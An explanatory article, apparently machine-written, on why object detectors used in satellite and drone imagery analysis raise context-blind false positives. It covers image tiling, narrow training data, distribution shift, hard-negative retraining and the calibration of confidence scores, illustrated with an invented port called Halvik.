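# Context-blind false positives in machine detection for imagery analysts, and interfaces that show a model's limits

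## Imagery analysis, object detectors and the kinds of context they lack

Imagery analysts study pictures from satellites, aircraft and drones, and report what is on the ground, what has changed and what the change probably means. Many now use object detectors, programs that scan an image and draw a box around anything resembling a vehicle, ship, aircraft or other item on a fixed list. Some of the boxes are wrong. Often a person would have avoided the error by looking at the surroundings, opening last month's image or reading a report from another source, but the program had little or none of that information. Such an error is a *context-blind false positive*: the box contains no object of the named type, and information from outside the box would have ruled out the detection.

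Halvik, an invented port on an estuary, has one quay, a crane that runs on rails along it, four grain silos and a yard where a farmers' cooperative parks its trucks. An army depot lies twenty kilometres inland, and an analyst has to find out whether the army has begun shipping equipment out through the port. On the newest satellite image, a detector marks the fishing boats in the harbour, a large ship at the quay and six trucks in the yard, and the analyst receives an alert headed "possible military loading". The marked ship is actually the crane, whose operator has swung its long boom parallel to the quay and lowered it over the water. From above, the boom makes a narrow, pale shape, with the machinery house about where a ship's bridge would be. The trucks are labelled correctly, but they carry grain.

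### The analyst's task

Imagery analysts work from more than the image. *Geospatial Intelligence (GEOINT) Basic Doctrine* (2018), from the National System for Geospatial Intelligence, the US government bodies that produce imagery intelligence, quotes the legal definition of imagery intelligence as information that comes from interpreting "imagery and collateral materials", where collateral means whatever else the analyst has. The doctrine gives the example of a group of buildings that an analyst has noted as belonging to a factory for a particular weapon. A roof seldom shows what people make under it, so a note like that tends to rely on the collateral.

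Laura Strater, Susan Coster and colleagues describe an imagery analyst's work as a hierarchy of goals in a task analysis that Trajectory, a geospatial trade magazine, published in 2018. At Halvik, the work would go roughly as follows. The analyst works out what the question requires and which sensors could answer it. She collects existing images and other data, judges how good and how recent they are, and requests new collection to fill any gaps. She searches the new image, identifies what is in it, compares it with earlier ones, and asks how and why things have moved.

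The article describes analysts' thinking with a model from the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues, in which people fit observations to a frame (an explanation that holds them together) and change the frame when too much does not fit. Six trucks in a port yard could fit either a harvest or a deployment. A skilled analyst tries both frames, and may go back to data she threw out because it meant nothing under the first. The article covers what analysts aim to do, but has no figures on how often they succeed.

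When US intelligence analysts write their report, they must follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence applies across the US intelligence agencies. They must use all relevant information available, weigh plausible rival explanations and describe the quality of their sources, including the chance of deception. The standards also set the terms for likelihood in seven bands, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5 per cent) through "likely" (55 to 80) to "almost certain" (95 to 99). Confidence describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement are, and analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst reporting on Halvik might therefore write that the army is very unlikely to have shipped vehicles that week, then add in a separate sentence that confidence in this is low because cloud covered the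 port on four days out of seven.

Analysts rarely have time to do all this at once. US forces expect a first report on urgent imagery within 24 hours and allow days or weeks for work that combines several kinds of intelligence. Analysts therefore tend to see a false detection when they have had the least time to gather the material that would show it is false.

### Why agencies use detectors at all

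Agencies put up with such errors because people cannot look at everything. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, which sells satellite imagery, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review what its satellites collect in a day. The figure appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. This is a vendor's estimate, and it presumably assumes that somebody inspects every part of every image, most of which no one has asked about. But the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency for imagery and mapping, says in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that its data could triple over five to ten years.

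The best-known response is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because drones were recording video faster than analysts could watch it. Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, describes Maven's core function as object detection, in which software finds and labels vehicles and equipment in the footage. NGA took over the geospatial side in January 2023, and users now see many of the resulting detections in Maven Smart System, a separate Palantir platform that also displays other data.

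It is less clear how far detectors have replaced searching by eye. Pierson, a former head of analysis at NGA, writes that US agencies still do most of this search by hand. MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency* reports that Rear Admiral Michael Baker of NGA described a different process in June 2026, in which computer vision runs first and helps show which images to look at, and the analyst then works out what they mean. Pierson was arguing for faster adoption and Baker was presenting his agency's plans, so each had a reason to stress one side.

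Where detectors run at scale, analysts have a new backlog of detections to review. Whitworth (2025), speaking as NGA's director in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, mentioned "the millions of detects we get a day" and said that the agency was using AI to sift them. If 1% of just one million daily detections were wrong, analysts would have 10,000 false detections to clear each day.

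### What a detector takes in and gives out

A detector's input is a grid of numbers, one for each pixel in each colour band. Engineers train it on images in which people have drawn boxes around the kinds of object it should find. It processes a large image in small squares, called tiles, and produces a list. Each line gives a type of object, the corners of a box and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The line for the crane might contain "ship", four coordinates and the number 0.88, but no reason for the label. The score is not a likelihood in ODNI's sense, and nobody can treat 0.88 as an 88 per cent chance without further checks. On drone video, an ordinary detector repeats the process frame by frame.

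Testers evaluate a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes people drew on the same image. They usually count a box as correct if it has the right label and overlaps a human-drawn box enough. Under one common rule, the area the two boxes share must be at least half of the total area they cover.

Suppose ten fishing boats lie in the harbour at Halvik, no larger vessel is in port, and the detector returns twelve boxes with the label "ship", which covers vessels of any size. Eight of the boxes sit on boats and are *true positives*. The other four, on the crane and on three floating pontoons, are *false positives*. Two boats have no box at all; these are *misses*, or false negatives. Two fractions sum up the result:

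- Precision = true positives ÷ all detections = 8 ÷ 12, or about 67 per cent.
- Recall = true positives ÷ all real objects = 8 ÷ 10, or 80 per cent.

Neither fraction counts the empty places that the detector rightly left unmarked, because almost all of an image is empty and there is no sensible way to count the places in it. Both fractions also give every box the same weight, however much trouble it causes. A pontoon marked as a fishing boat takes a second of the analyst's time, while a box marked as a large ship at a quay near an army depot sets off an alert.

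### Four kinds of context

The analyst can dismiss the crane using information the detector never receives. *Human-On-The-Loop*, a 2020 article by Arthur, Ayers and colleagues at NGA and the research organisation MITRE, traces an analyst's context to other intelligence disciplines, such as intercepted signals and human sources, and to knowledge of geography, history, engineering, economics and more. Most of the context that bears on a single box falls into four kinds, based on where the information is found.

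| Context | Evidence that the "ship" is no ship | Evidence that the trucks are civilian | Does it reach an ordinary single-image detector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings in the image | Crane rails run under its base | Grain trailers stand beside them | In part |
| History of the site | Two years of images show the same shape at the same quay | The yard fills with trucks every August | No |
| Geography and function | The chart shows mud at low tide on that side of the quay | The yard belongs to a farmers' cooperative | No |
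| Reporting from other sources | No ship's transponder is sending from the berth | An informant places the army's trucks at the depot | No |

An ordinary detector receives only the surroundings that fall within the same tile as the object. If the edge of the tile cuts off the rails, the model cannot use them. Even a very good model cannot use earlier images, a chart or reports, because its input is a grid of numbers from one date. Training may give a model some crude geography, for instance that long pale shapes against dark water are mostly ships, but at Halvik that regularity produces the error.

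The four kinds of context differ in weight. Two years of images showing the same shape in the same place nearly settle the matter. A silent transponder is weak evidence, since a crew can switch it off, and a naval crew on a covert mission probably would. Context can also mislead. A yard full of grain trucks in August would be one of the best places for an army to hide vehicles at Halvik, and an analyst who was sure the yard held only harvest traffic would dismiss them. This is one reason ODNI tells analysts not to let earlier judgements unduly constrain them when new information appears.

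Some of the history exists only in the analyst's memory. Arthur and colleagues argue that analysts build a mental picture of an area by examining many images of it, and that those who examine fewer will lose some of their feel for faint signs. They support this with an analogy to London taxi drivers, whose knowledge of the streets grows with use, but report no test on analysts. They suggest dividing the work between machines, which are good at fast repetition without fatigue and at finding patterns in large data sets, and people, who are better at setting priorities, handling the unexpected and understanding context.

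The same authors claimed that one can automate the "GEO" in GEOINT (geospatial intelligence), but not the "INT". That claim now needs qualifying, because by 2024 US Central Command's version of Maven Smart System drew on 179 data sources, according to the reporting that CSIS cites, and a former Maven technology chief has described language models that take in thousands of detections and pick out patterns over time. The two years of images that would expose the crane may well be in the same software as the false detection. But the detector drew its box without using those images, so an analyst or a later program still has to connect them to the detection.

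### A correct box with the wrong meaning

The trucks at Halvik are a different problem. The detector's list includes "truck", and it correctly labelled six trucks. Testers would score all six as true positives, giving 100 per cent precision for trucks. But the analyst had asked for military vehicles, so all six were false alarms for her. In this error, *misread significance*, a person or a rule that turns detections into alerts wrongly treats a correctly named object as important. Better truck recognition will not fix it, whereas more training images of cranes might fix the first error.

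Which of the two errors has occurred depends as much on the detector's list of types as on the scene. Suppose another detector's list includes "military truck" and it gives that label to the same six vehicles. All six detections are then false positives, and they are context-blind because the yard and its history would have ruled them out. An analyst therefore learns little from a precision figure until she knows what the labels were and whether they match her question.

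Not every false positive is context-blind. If a detector labels an inflatable decoy as a tank among real tanks at a tank base, the label is wrong, but the surroundings, history and function of the site all support the detection. Context would not have helped unless some source had reported the decoy. Whether a false positive counts as context-blind also depends on what is on file, because there is no history to consult when the first image of a site arrives.

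For military users, an object's meaning can matter more than its name. Whitworth said that nothing in targeting is more vital than distinguishing combatants from non-combatants, and the label "truck" does not make that distinction. Finer labels help somewhat. Pierson notes that "tank" or "truck" is often enough for analysis, but that targeting may require telling a T-72 tank from a T-90. Pierson adds that the training data for such distinctions are hard to get and become outdated as adversaries modify their equipment. But even the finest label describes only what an object looks like. If the army hired the cooperative's trucks to carry ammunition, they could look just as they did the week before, and only a record of their movements or a report from elsewhere would show the difference.

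## How narrow training data and small image tiles produce false detections

The software labels the crane at Halvik a "ship" within seconds. It cuts the image into tiles, turns each tile into numbers that describe shapes and textures, scores possible bounding boxes and discards duplicates. The error starts earlier, with the images engineers used to train the model.

### Cutting the image into tiles

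A satellite scene is too large for a detector to process in one piece. At 30 centimetres per pixel, a scene ten kilometres on a side has about 33,000 pixels along each edge, more than a billion in all, while detectors commonly take squares 640 or 1,024 pixels wide. Shrinking the whole scene to 640 pixels wide would make each pixel cover nearly 16 metres, too coarse to show a truck. Engineers therefore keep the full resolution, cut the scene into roughly 2,800 tiles, each 640 pixels wide, and run the detector on each tile separately.

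A 640-pixel tile at that resolution covers 192 metres of ground. A three-kilometre runway spans about 16 tiles, each showing a strip of concrete with some grass beside it, so no single tile is recognisable as part of an airfield. If the detector labels a fuel trailer near the runway as a missile launcher, an analyst can zoom out, see the terminal and the airliners, and question why a launcher would be parked there. The detector can't use those surroundings because it processes only the tile.

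Tile sizes vary with the job. De Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Scale Geostatistical Methane Monitoring with Part-based Object Detection*, searched France for biodigesters, farm plants that make gas from manure and crop waste, and began with tiles about 512 metres wide. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, looked for cars in tiles 112 pixels wide. At 12.5 centimetres per pixel, each tile covered 14 metres, enough for a car and a little of its surroundings. They chose small tiles because the image generator that supplied part of their training data handles small objects badly, not because of how much of the scene a detector needs.

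Cutting an image into tiles also splits objects that lie across an edge, so a detector may find such an object twice or miss it. To avoid this, *Where Can I Park?* (2025), a project that maps disabled parking spaces from aerial photographs, joins four neighbouring tiles into a square and slides the square along, assuming that no space is wider than 100 pixels. Overlapping tiles work on the same principle. At Halvik, they would ensure that at least one tile held the whole crane boom, but that tile would still be only 192 metres across.

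### From pixels to boxes

*Automating the Wildfire Detection and Scheduling Pipeline with Maneuverable Earth Observation Satellites* (Pearl, Warner and Lee, 2026) describes YOLOv11, a widely used detector, as having three parts. The *backbone* extracts features. Most of its layers are convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights over the image and output a high number wherever the pixels match the grid's pattern. Early layers tend to respond to edges and later ones to combinations of edges, such as a long shape with a block at one end. The *neck* combines coarse and fine features, and the *head* turns them into object types, bounding boxes and confidence scores.

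YOLO models do all this in one pass. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that might hold an object, then classify each region using mainly the features inside it. In these detectors, the crane rails can affect the label only to the extent that earlier layers have mixed them into the boom's features.

The detector usually produces several overlapping boxes for one object, so the software thins them with non-maximum suppression. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes other boxes of the same type that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. If the detector puts two "ship" boxes on the boom, with scores of 0.88 and 0.61, the software deletes the one with the lower score. It then converts positions in the tile into positions in the scene and merges duplicates from neighbouring tiles. These steps use only the boxes and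 their scores, so a false box remains if no higher-scoring box of the same type overlaps it enough.

Developers sort the remaining errors with tools such as TIDE, which divides detection errors into types. Adeniji et al. (2026) define these types in *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection*. A *classification* error is a well-placed box with the wrong label on a listed object, a *duplicate* is an extra box on an object already found, and a *background* error is a box that overlaps almost no labelled object. If the Halvik detector's list does not include cranes, TIDE counts a box on a crane as a background error, along with boxes on waves and shadows, so a developer who reads only the totals will not learn that cranes are the problem.

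### Why a detector may ignore what is in its tile

Each number in a network's feature map depends on a limited patch of the tile, called its *receptive field*. Suppose every layer combines 3 × 3 neighbouring values and halves the width of the map. After one layer, each number depends on a patch 3 pixels wide. Neighbouring numbers now stand for points two pixels apart, so a second layer widens the patch to 3 + 2 × 2 = 7 pixels. In general, a layer with a window k values wide adds (k − 1) times the current spacing, measured in original pixels. Three more layers widen the patch to 15, 31 and then 63 pixels. At Halvik, 63 pixels is 19 metres, which is wide enough to include a truck and its neighbours but not the grain silos.

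Modern detectors have many more layers than this, and some also have attention steps, which can pass information between distant parts of a tile. Their theoretical receptive field often covers the whole tile. In a purely convolutional network, however, pixels near the middle of the field affect the result through many more paths than pixels at the edge, so they tend to influence it more.

Training matters at least as much as tile size. It adjusts the network's weights so that its boxes more closely match the ones people drew. If the hull alone was enough to identify a ship in nearly every training image, giving weight to the quay or the rails would hardly have reduced the error, and the network would have been unlikely to learn to do so. A bigger tile does not change this unless the training set also includes objects that can be identified only from their surroundings.

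### What the training set leaves out

A detector can only give a candidate box a label from a fixed list of types or, in effect, call it background. If "crane" is not on the list, the detector should treat a crane as background. Whether it does depends on whether the crane's boom looks more like the empty places in the training images or the ships, and it seems likely to look more like the ships.

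Longer lists of object types may help. *LEVIRDet* (2026) introduced a dataset of overhead images with 159 types. A detector trained on it reached a mean average precision of 54.6 on AOSD, an outside benchmark. This score summarizes precision across all levels of recall, averaged over object types, on a scale of 0 to 100. Three versions of another detector, each trained on an older public dataset, scored 11.8 (xView), 28.3 (DIOR) and 37.0 (DOTA). The new dataset is also very large and the new detector has a different design, so the gain can't be attributed to the longer list alone.

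Inconsistent labels also complicate comparisons like this. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) points out that datasets name, split and merge object types differently, so a test can count a sensible label as wrong. For example, a test that expects "truck" may count "vehicle" as an error, even though nothing in the scene caused the mismatch.

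Open-set detectors replace the closed list with names typed in by the user, so an analyst could ask for "crane", but three of them did poorly when Fang and colleagues tested them on cars in aerial images of Utah. They scored between 9 and 18 out of 100 on AP50 (average precision with the half-overlap rule for a correct box), while ordinary detectors trained on cars elsewhere scored at least 50. The researchers think the open-set models were trained on too few aerial images. The models tested were available by mid-2025, and newer ones may do better.

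Many training sets also contain too few images without the target object. *LS-SSDD-v1.0*, which presents a dataset of ships in satellite radar images, notes that every image in the existing sets held at least one ship. It argues that a model trained on such images may not learn what empty sea and land look like and will raise more false alarms. De Senneville and colleagues included 163 tiles without biodigesters alongside 163 with them. In the French department of Marne, where they tested the model, 5,069 of 5,096 tiles had no biodigester. A sample of 163 can hardly include every kind of roof, tank and farmyard in a department.

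*AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (2026) shows this effect in tests of a ship detector that decides which tiles a satellite should send to the ground. At a deliberately low alert threshold, about a quarter of the detector's detections were false, and about a fifth of the transmitted tiles contained only false alarms.

### Harbours and islands

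Labels normally mark objects but not their surroundings. *Scene-aware SAR ship detection guided by unsupervised sea-land segmentation* (2025) notes that datasets for ship detection in SAR (synthetic aperture radar, which forms images from reflected radio waves) do not label which pixels are sea and which are land. According to *HARBOR* (2026), early ship detectors masked out the land before they searched. A learned detector without a mask has to separate ships from shore by appearance. *Enhancing, Refining, and Fusing* (2025) explains that this is hard in radar images because coastlines often return about as much signal as ships do, and small islands can look like ships. *RSTNet* (2026) still describes false positives as prevalent in cluttered scenes. A land mask would not prevent every false positive. The boom at Halvik hangs over water, so a mask that followed the edge of the quay would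 not cover it.

*Machine Learning and Satellite Image Analytics for Port Security*, by the US research company Galois, describes a ship detector that the company trained on radar images annotated by experts. In one held-out example from the same collection, the model found all five ships beside a port and marked none of the docks as ships. Galois then tested it on an image of the Singapore Strait from a different commercial radar satellite, operated by ICEYE. The model had little trouble with ships in open water, but around the harbours it missed some docked ships and sometimes marked port structures as ships.

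Galois gives no error counts, so the case shows that the failure happens but not how often. The cause may have been the combination of a cluttered setting and an unfamiliar sensor. The model failed when both were present, but it could handle docks in images from its own collection and open water in images from the new satellite. Galois mentions the type of satellite, the angle of capture and small changes in illumination as sources of difficulty.

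A person looking at the same harbour might not see what makes it difficult for a detector. *Investigations Into Image Interpretability For Machine Learning* (Taylor, Noboa and colleagues, 2023), a briefing that MITRE prepared for the US Army, reports that background clutter affects a detector's false alarm rate, but that in one set of overhead car images clutter had little correlation with how well people could identify the cars. The rating scale that intelligence agencies use for image quality measures human perception, so a good rating does not guarantee that a detector will do well on the image.

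Pearl and colleagues trained one of their wildfire detectors on a thousand simulated infrared satellite images. Every image contained one to five fires and placed the satellite directly above land. When the researchers ran the system over a whole mission, it repeatedly marked small groups of islands as wildfires, one of them with a confidence score of 0.73. In daylight the islands were bright spots on a dark sea, much like fires on dark ground.

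In the training images, brightness against a dark background was a good guide to fire, and there were no bright islands in open ocean to serve as counterexamples. Small tiles cannot explain the error, because each image was 128 pixels wide and covered hundreds of kilometres, enough to show the sea around the islands. An analyst could identify the islands with only a map.

Repeated satellite passes did not reliably remove false detections. The system updates its confidence with each pass and puts anything above 95 per cent on a priority list. Glints from desert ground at night mostly dropped out after later passes, while islands often ended up on the list. Under a simple Bayesian update that starts from even odds and treats each pass as independent evidence, three scores of 73 per cent would combine to just over 95 per cent. But the passes are not independent, because an island looks much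 the same on every daytime pass and causes the same error each time.

### New regions, seasons and sensors

The ICEYE image is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is used on. The region, season, sensor or viewing angle may differ. Viewing angle matters a good deal for tall objects. In a slanted view, the top of Halvik's crane shifts sideways in the image, which changes the crane's outline even though the crane hasn't moved.

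Fang and colleagues measured the effect of region on car detection. They trained four kinds of detector on aerial images from Selwyn, New Zealand, or on the DOTA dataset, and tested them in Utah, where AP50 ranged from 50 to 71. Neither resolution nor mismatched class lists can explain much of this result, because all the images had the same pixel size and the detectors looked for only one class, "small vehicle".

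The researchers then generated artificial images in the style of Utah, using real Utah images labelled only for whether a vehicle was present, and added them to the training data. The score for Faster R-CNN, starting from DOTA, rose from 52.5 to 75.5, while the score for the newer YOLOv8 rose only from 71.4 to 75.7. How much performance drops in a new region evidently depends a lot on the detector.

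A lower AP50 can come from false positives or from misses. De Senneville and colleagues report the two separately. In the Grand Est region, where they had gathered their training sites, their detector found 188 of 224 known biodigesters (84 per cent), and 81 per cent of its detections were correct. In Bretagne, on the other side of France, it found 96 of 179 (54 per cent), and 71 per cent of its detections were correct. Recall fell by 30 points and precision by 10. In an unfamiliar place, then, the analyst may get a few more false detections and far fewer correct ones, and the boxes on her screen won't show her what the detector missed.

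Results elsewhere vary widely:

- *FOTBCD* (2026) tested models that mark changed buildings, scoring the overlap between marked and true changes from 0 to 1. Two models trained on geographically narrow datasets scored 0.30 and 0.34 on images from across France. A model trained on the French images scored 0.70 on one of the narrow datasets but only 0.30 on the other, so broader training helped in one case out of two.
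- *A Deep Learning Pipeline for Solid Waste Detection in Remote Sensing Images* (2025) moved a classifier from green Lombardy in Italy to dry Attica in Greece. Accuracy fell by only about 4 points, to 89 per cent. The Greek images came from a satellite that had also supplied some of the training images, at the same resolution, and the model had to judge whole 150-metre tiles without drawing boxes.
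- *GeoCrossBench* (2025) changed the sensor's wavelength bands. Scores dropped substantially when the test images had extra bands, and much further when they shared no band with the training images.
- *CrossEarth-SAR* (2026) changed both the region and the polarization of the radar, meaning the orientation of its radio waves. In one such test of labelling land cover, its large model, the best of those compared, had an average overlap of just 25 per cent with the correct labels.

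The Greek result suggests that a model can still work in a new landscape if the sensor stays the same, but one classifier of rubbish dumps is weak evidence for a general rule. The sensor tests involve land cover and other stationary features. *GeoCrossBench* warns that even a model with perfect scores on those tests might do poorly on moving objects, which military analysts often want to find.

Seasons have had less attention in these tests. Kim and Moghimi (2026), in *Multimodal Urban Tree Detection from Satellite and Street-Level Imagery*, note that bare trees are harder to detect from above because they lack many of the features that identify a crown, and that tree detectors usually transfer only to cities with similar layout and vegetation. A vehicle detector trained on summer images could instead produce false detections in winter, when leafless hedges and half-melted snow form dark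 rectangles absent from its training data. Maven's detectors have reportedly struggled in snow and jungle. Such shifts can also make confidence scores misleading, since a detector may make errors in a new kind of scene without giving them low scores.

### When the background does the work

The errors described so far occur because detectors make too little use of an object's surroundings, but detectors can also rely on them too much. If every ship in the training set is on dark water, the water predicts the label nearly as well as the hull does, and the model may learn to use it. The model can then mark a pale object on water as a ship and miss a ship in dry dock.

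Both failures come from training, which makes a model rely on whatever pixels predicted the label in the training images, whether the link was causal or coincidental. The model tends to ignore the background if the objects appear in front of many different ones, but if they always appear in front of the same one, it can treat that background as part of the object.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed with ordinary photographs that a classifier makes more errors at places missing from its training data. The photographs came from twenty camera traps, fixed cameras that animals set off by walking past. The researchers trained a classifier on images from ten sites, then tested it on other days at those sites and on nine new sites. It misnamed about 19 per cent of animals at the familiar sites and 41 per cent at the new ones. Cropping the images tightly around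 the animals, which removed most of the background, lowered the error rates to about 8 and 20 per cent, but the rate at new sites was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. Lighting, distance and the animals' poses presumably account for some of the remaining gap. *WildIng* (2026) pairs this camera-trap dataset with images from the Serengeti to test models across continents.

Rosenfeld and colleagues, in *The Elephant in the Room* (2018), changed the scene more directly. They cut an object out of one photograph, pasted it at different positions in another and ran a detector on the results. The detector missed an elephant pasted into a living room in many positions. In some positions, the elephant also changed the labels of other objects, including objects it did not touch. The paper demonstrates the effect with examples and does not estimate how often it would happen in natural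 images. Pasted objects also have hard edges and mismatched lighting, which may account for part of the effect.

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao and colleagues separated the effects of object and background on image classification. They took photographs from nine broad classes, such as dogs, fish and wheeled vehicles, and made versions with the object removed, with the background removed, or with the object on a background from another photograph. Models could name the class well above chance from the background alone. In a deliberate attack that paired each object with the worst available background, a model failed on up to 87.5 per cent of images whose objects it could otherwise recognise. Everyday backgrounds do far less harm. More accurate models also tended to depend less on the background, so the 2020 numbers may not apply to current detectors.

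Researchers are still studying this dependence. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that recognition declines steadily as "semantic distance" increases. It uses objects on plain black, plain white and noise backgrounds as controls, to measure how much a model can recognise from the object alone.

Analysts can't assume these numbers hold for satellite images. Photographers frame their subjects, so photographs of fish come with water or anglers. No photographer frames a satellite image, although dataset builders still choose the sites. The overhead tests across regions don't show how much the background contributes either, because they change the objects, the ground and the light at once. A closer equivalent would be to paste the same vehicles into a port, an army depot and a farmyard, then compare the scores.

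A detector that uses an object's surroundings may not use them as an analyst does. It may have learned only that ships and dark pixels appear together. Designs that give a detector more context can have the same weakness.

### Training on look-alikes

The usual remedy is to collect the detector's false detections, label those places as empty, and train it again. Developers call these examples *hard negatives*. They help more than randomly chosen empty tiles, because a model already rejects most grass and open water and learns little from more examples of either.

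De Senneville and colleagues trained a biodigester detector, ran it over a large area, and inspected the most confident detections that matched no known biodigester. The false detections included industrial zones, oil storage sites and farms. The team added the 100 most confident false detections to the training set as background and retrained the model. After two such rounds, they tested each version of the model on a validation set that included look-alikes kept out of training.

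| Model | Background tiles in training | Mean AP50, from 0 to 1 | AP50 for whole sites | AP50 for digestion tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 163 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| After 100 look-alikes | 263 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| After 200 look-alikes | 363 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Most of the gain in the mean came from tanks in the second round. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to separate biodigester tanks from similar structures such as oil tanks. That is plausible, but the jump is odd after almost no change in the first round, and a single training sequence cannot show whether it would happen again. The whole-site score rose more evenly. The team found that adding more correct examples, by contrast, brought little benefit, since biodigesters look much alike and the model had already learned their appearance.

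The team had to inspect the detections by eye because its database was incomplete. In Grand Est, the detector marked 311 sites, of which 188 matched the database. Of the other 123, 63 were real biodigesters that the database had missed. If the team had fed all 123 back as negative examples, it would have trained the model to reject real sites. Intelligence analysts face a similar danger, because the objects most worth finding may well be missing from every database.

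Adding more empty images does not always help. *A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris* (2025) added background-only images to the training set of a river-litter detector to cut false positives from reflections and changing light. The study describes a "dilution effect", in which the model trains on fewer examples of the objects it has to find as the share of empty images grows. Adding look-alikes carries a related risk. If the Halvik developers add hundreds of cranes labelled as background, the model may begin to miss real ships moored under cranes, unless the developers also add many examples of such ships.

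The method's main limit is that somebody has to find each error first. A hundred tiles of quayside cranes should help with those cranes, and perhaps with other long structures over water, but may do nothing for a floating pipeline or a row of mussel rafts at the next port. A team can collect look-alikes only from places it has searched and checked, which for military work will often exclude the places that matter. In Bretagne, de Senneville and colleagues found that 54 of 185 detections were still wrong.

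Labelling look-alikes as background in the training data will not work for all of them. *A False-Positive-Centric Framework for Object Detection Disambiguation* (2025), which draws on drone surveys of a test minefield, gives the example of the PMN-1 landmine, a short black cylinder that resembles a hockey puck from above at most resolutions. If the mine and the puck have the same pixels, labelling pucks as background can only lower the detector's score for both, so it would raise fewer false alarms but miss more mines. Telling them apart requires a sharper image or information from outside the patch, such as a record of who has been laying mines in that field.

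## Confidence scores, alert thresholds and rare targets

Most systems show the analyst only detections that score above an alert threshold. Training a model on look-alikes lowers their scores, which keeps some of them off her screen, but the crane at Halvik scored 0.88, high enough to raise an alert.

### How a detector produces a score

For each candidate box and each type of object, the head of the network calculates a raw number called a *logit*, which can be negative or positive and has no fixed limit. A simple function then converts the logit into a score between 0 and 1. Many detectors use the sigmoid function, where z is the logit:

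score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Some detectors use the sigmoid function, which turns a logit of 0 into a score of 0.5, a logit of 2 into 0.88 and a logit of 4.6 into 0.99. Others, including Faster R-CNN, use softmax, which makes the scores for all object types and "background" add up to 1. Both functions produce numbers that look like probabilities, but neither ensures that they match how often the detector is right. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a network that classified images by whether they contained a vehicle and produced scores too close to 0 or 1.

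Training is part of the cause. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, studied classifiers, which label a whole image. Training lowers a *loss*, a penalty that grows when the network gives the correct label a low score. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still reduce the loss by raising the scores. In one run, errors on test images fell from 29 to 27 per cent while the loss on those images rose, so the network chose the correct label more often even though its probabilities became less accurate.

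Confidence scores are more complicated for detectors because the scores also reflect how well the box fits, and because nearly all the places a detector examines are background. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that post-processing, the software's later steps, can considerably change how well the scores match the results.

### Measuring the mismatch

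A detector is well calibrated if about 90 per cent of its detections with scores near 0.9 are correct, about 60 per cent of those near 0.6, and so on. The usual summary is *expected calibration error*. Testers sort detections into bins by score, compare the average score in each bin with the share that were correct, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

calibration error = sum over bins of (detections in bin ÷ all detections) × |share correct − average score|

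For a detector, the share correct is the precision within the bin. Objects that the detector missed have no score, so they do not count at all. Here is an invented example with 1,000 detections in five bins:

| Score range | Detections | Average score | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 400 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 200 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
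| 0.4 to 0.6 | 150 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.030 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 150 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.045 |

The weighted gaps add up to a calibration error of 0.14. With an alert threshold of 0.8, however, the analyst sees only the detections in the bottom row, where the gap is 0.30.

The average calibration error can fall a lot without any improvement in the alerts. If the testers also count 9,000 boxes that score about 0.01 and are all wrong, the error drops to 0.023, but 40 per cent of the alerts are still false. A calibration figure therefore means little unless the testers state the lowest score they counted.

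### Calibration results for recent detectors

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes filmed from cars, then tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. These are the results for three of them:

| Detector | Calibration error, clear | Rain | Night | Fall in mean AP50 at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
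| YOLO11m | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 50% |
| DETR | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 63% |

The YOLO model lost more than half its accuracy at night, yet its calibration error did not rise. This may be partly because many of its new errors were missed objects, which have no confidence scores. A large number of low-confidence boxes could also have kept the calibration error low. DETR, a transformer-based detector, had a mean AP50 of only 0.28 in clear weather, so its poor calibration may reflect this training run more than transformers in general.

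There is less evidence for overhead images. In *Correctness Metric Matters*, Zhang and Su (2026) measured calibration on infrared images from drones, in which a person covers on average 0.09 per cent of the picture. They used a version of calibration error that also accounts for how well the box fits. An ordinary YOLO detector had an error of 0.065 to 0.069, depending on how much the people stood out from the background. Adding a common training term meant to improve calibration raised the error to between 0.068 and 0.076.

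They trace the problem to the half-overlap rule for a correct box. If a box 4 pixels wide and 12 high shifts two pixels sideways and one down, the overlap (shared area divided by combined area) falls to 30 per cent. The training term therefore marked as wrong many boxes that were visibly on a person, and lowered their scores. Vehicles in satellite images are small enough for this to matter. At 30 centimetres per pixel, a car is about six pixels wide, and shifting its box two pixels sideways cuts the overlap to exactly half.

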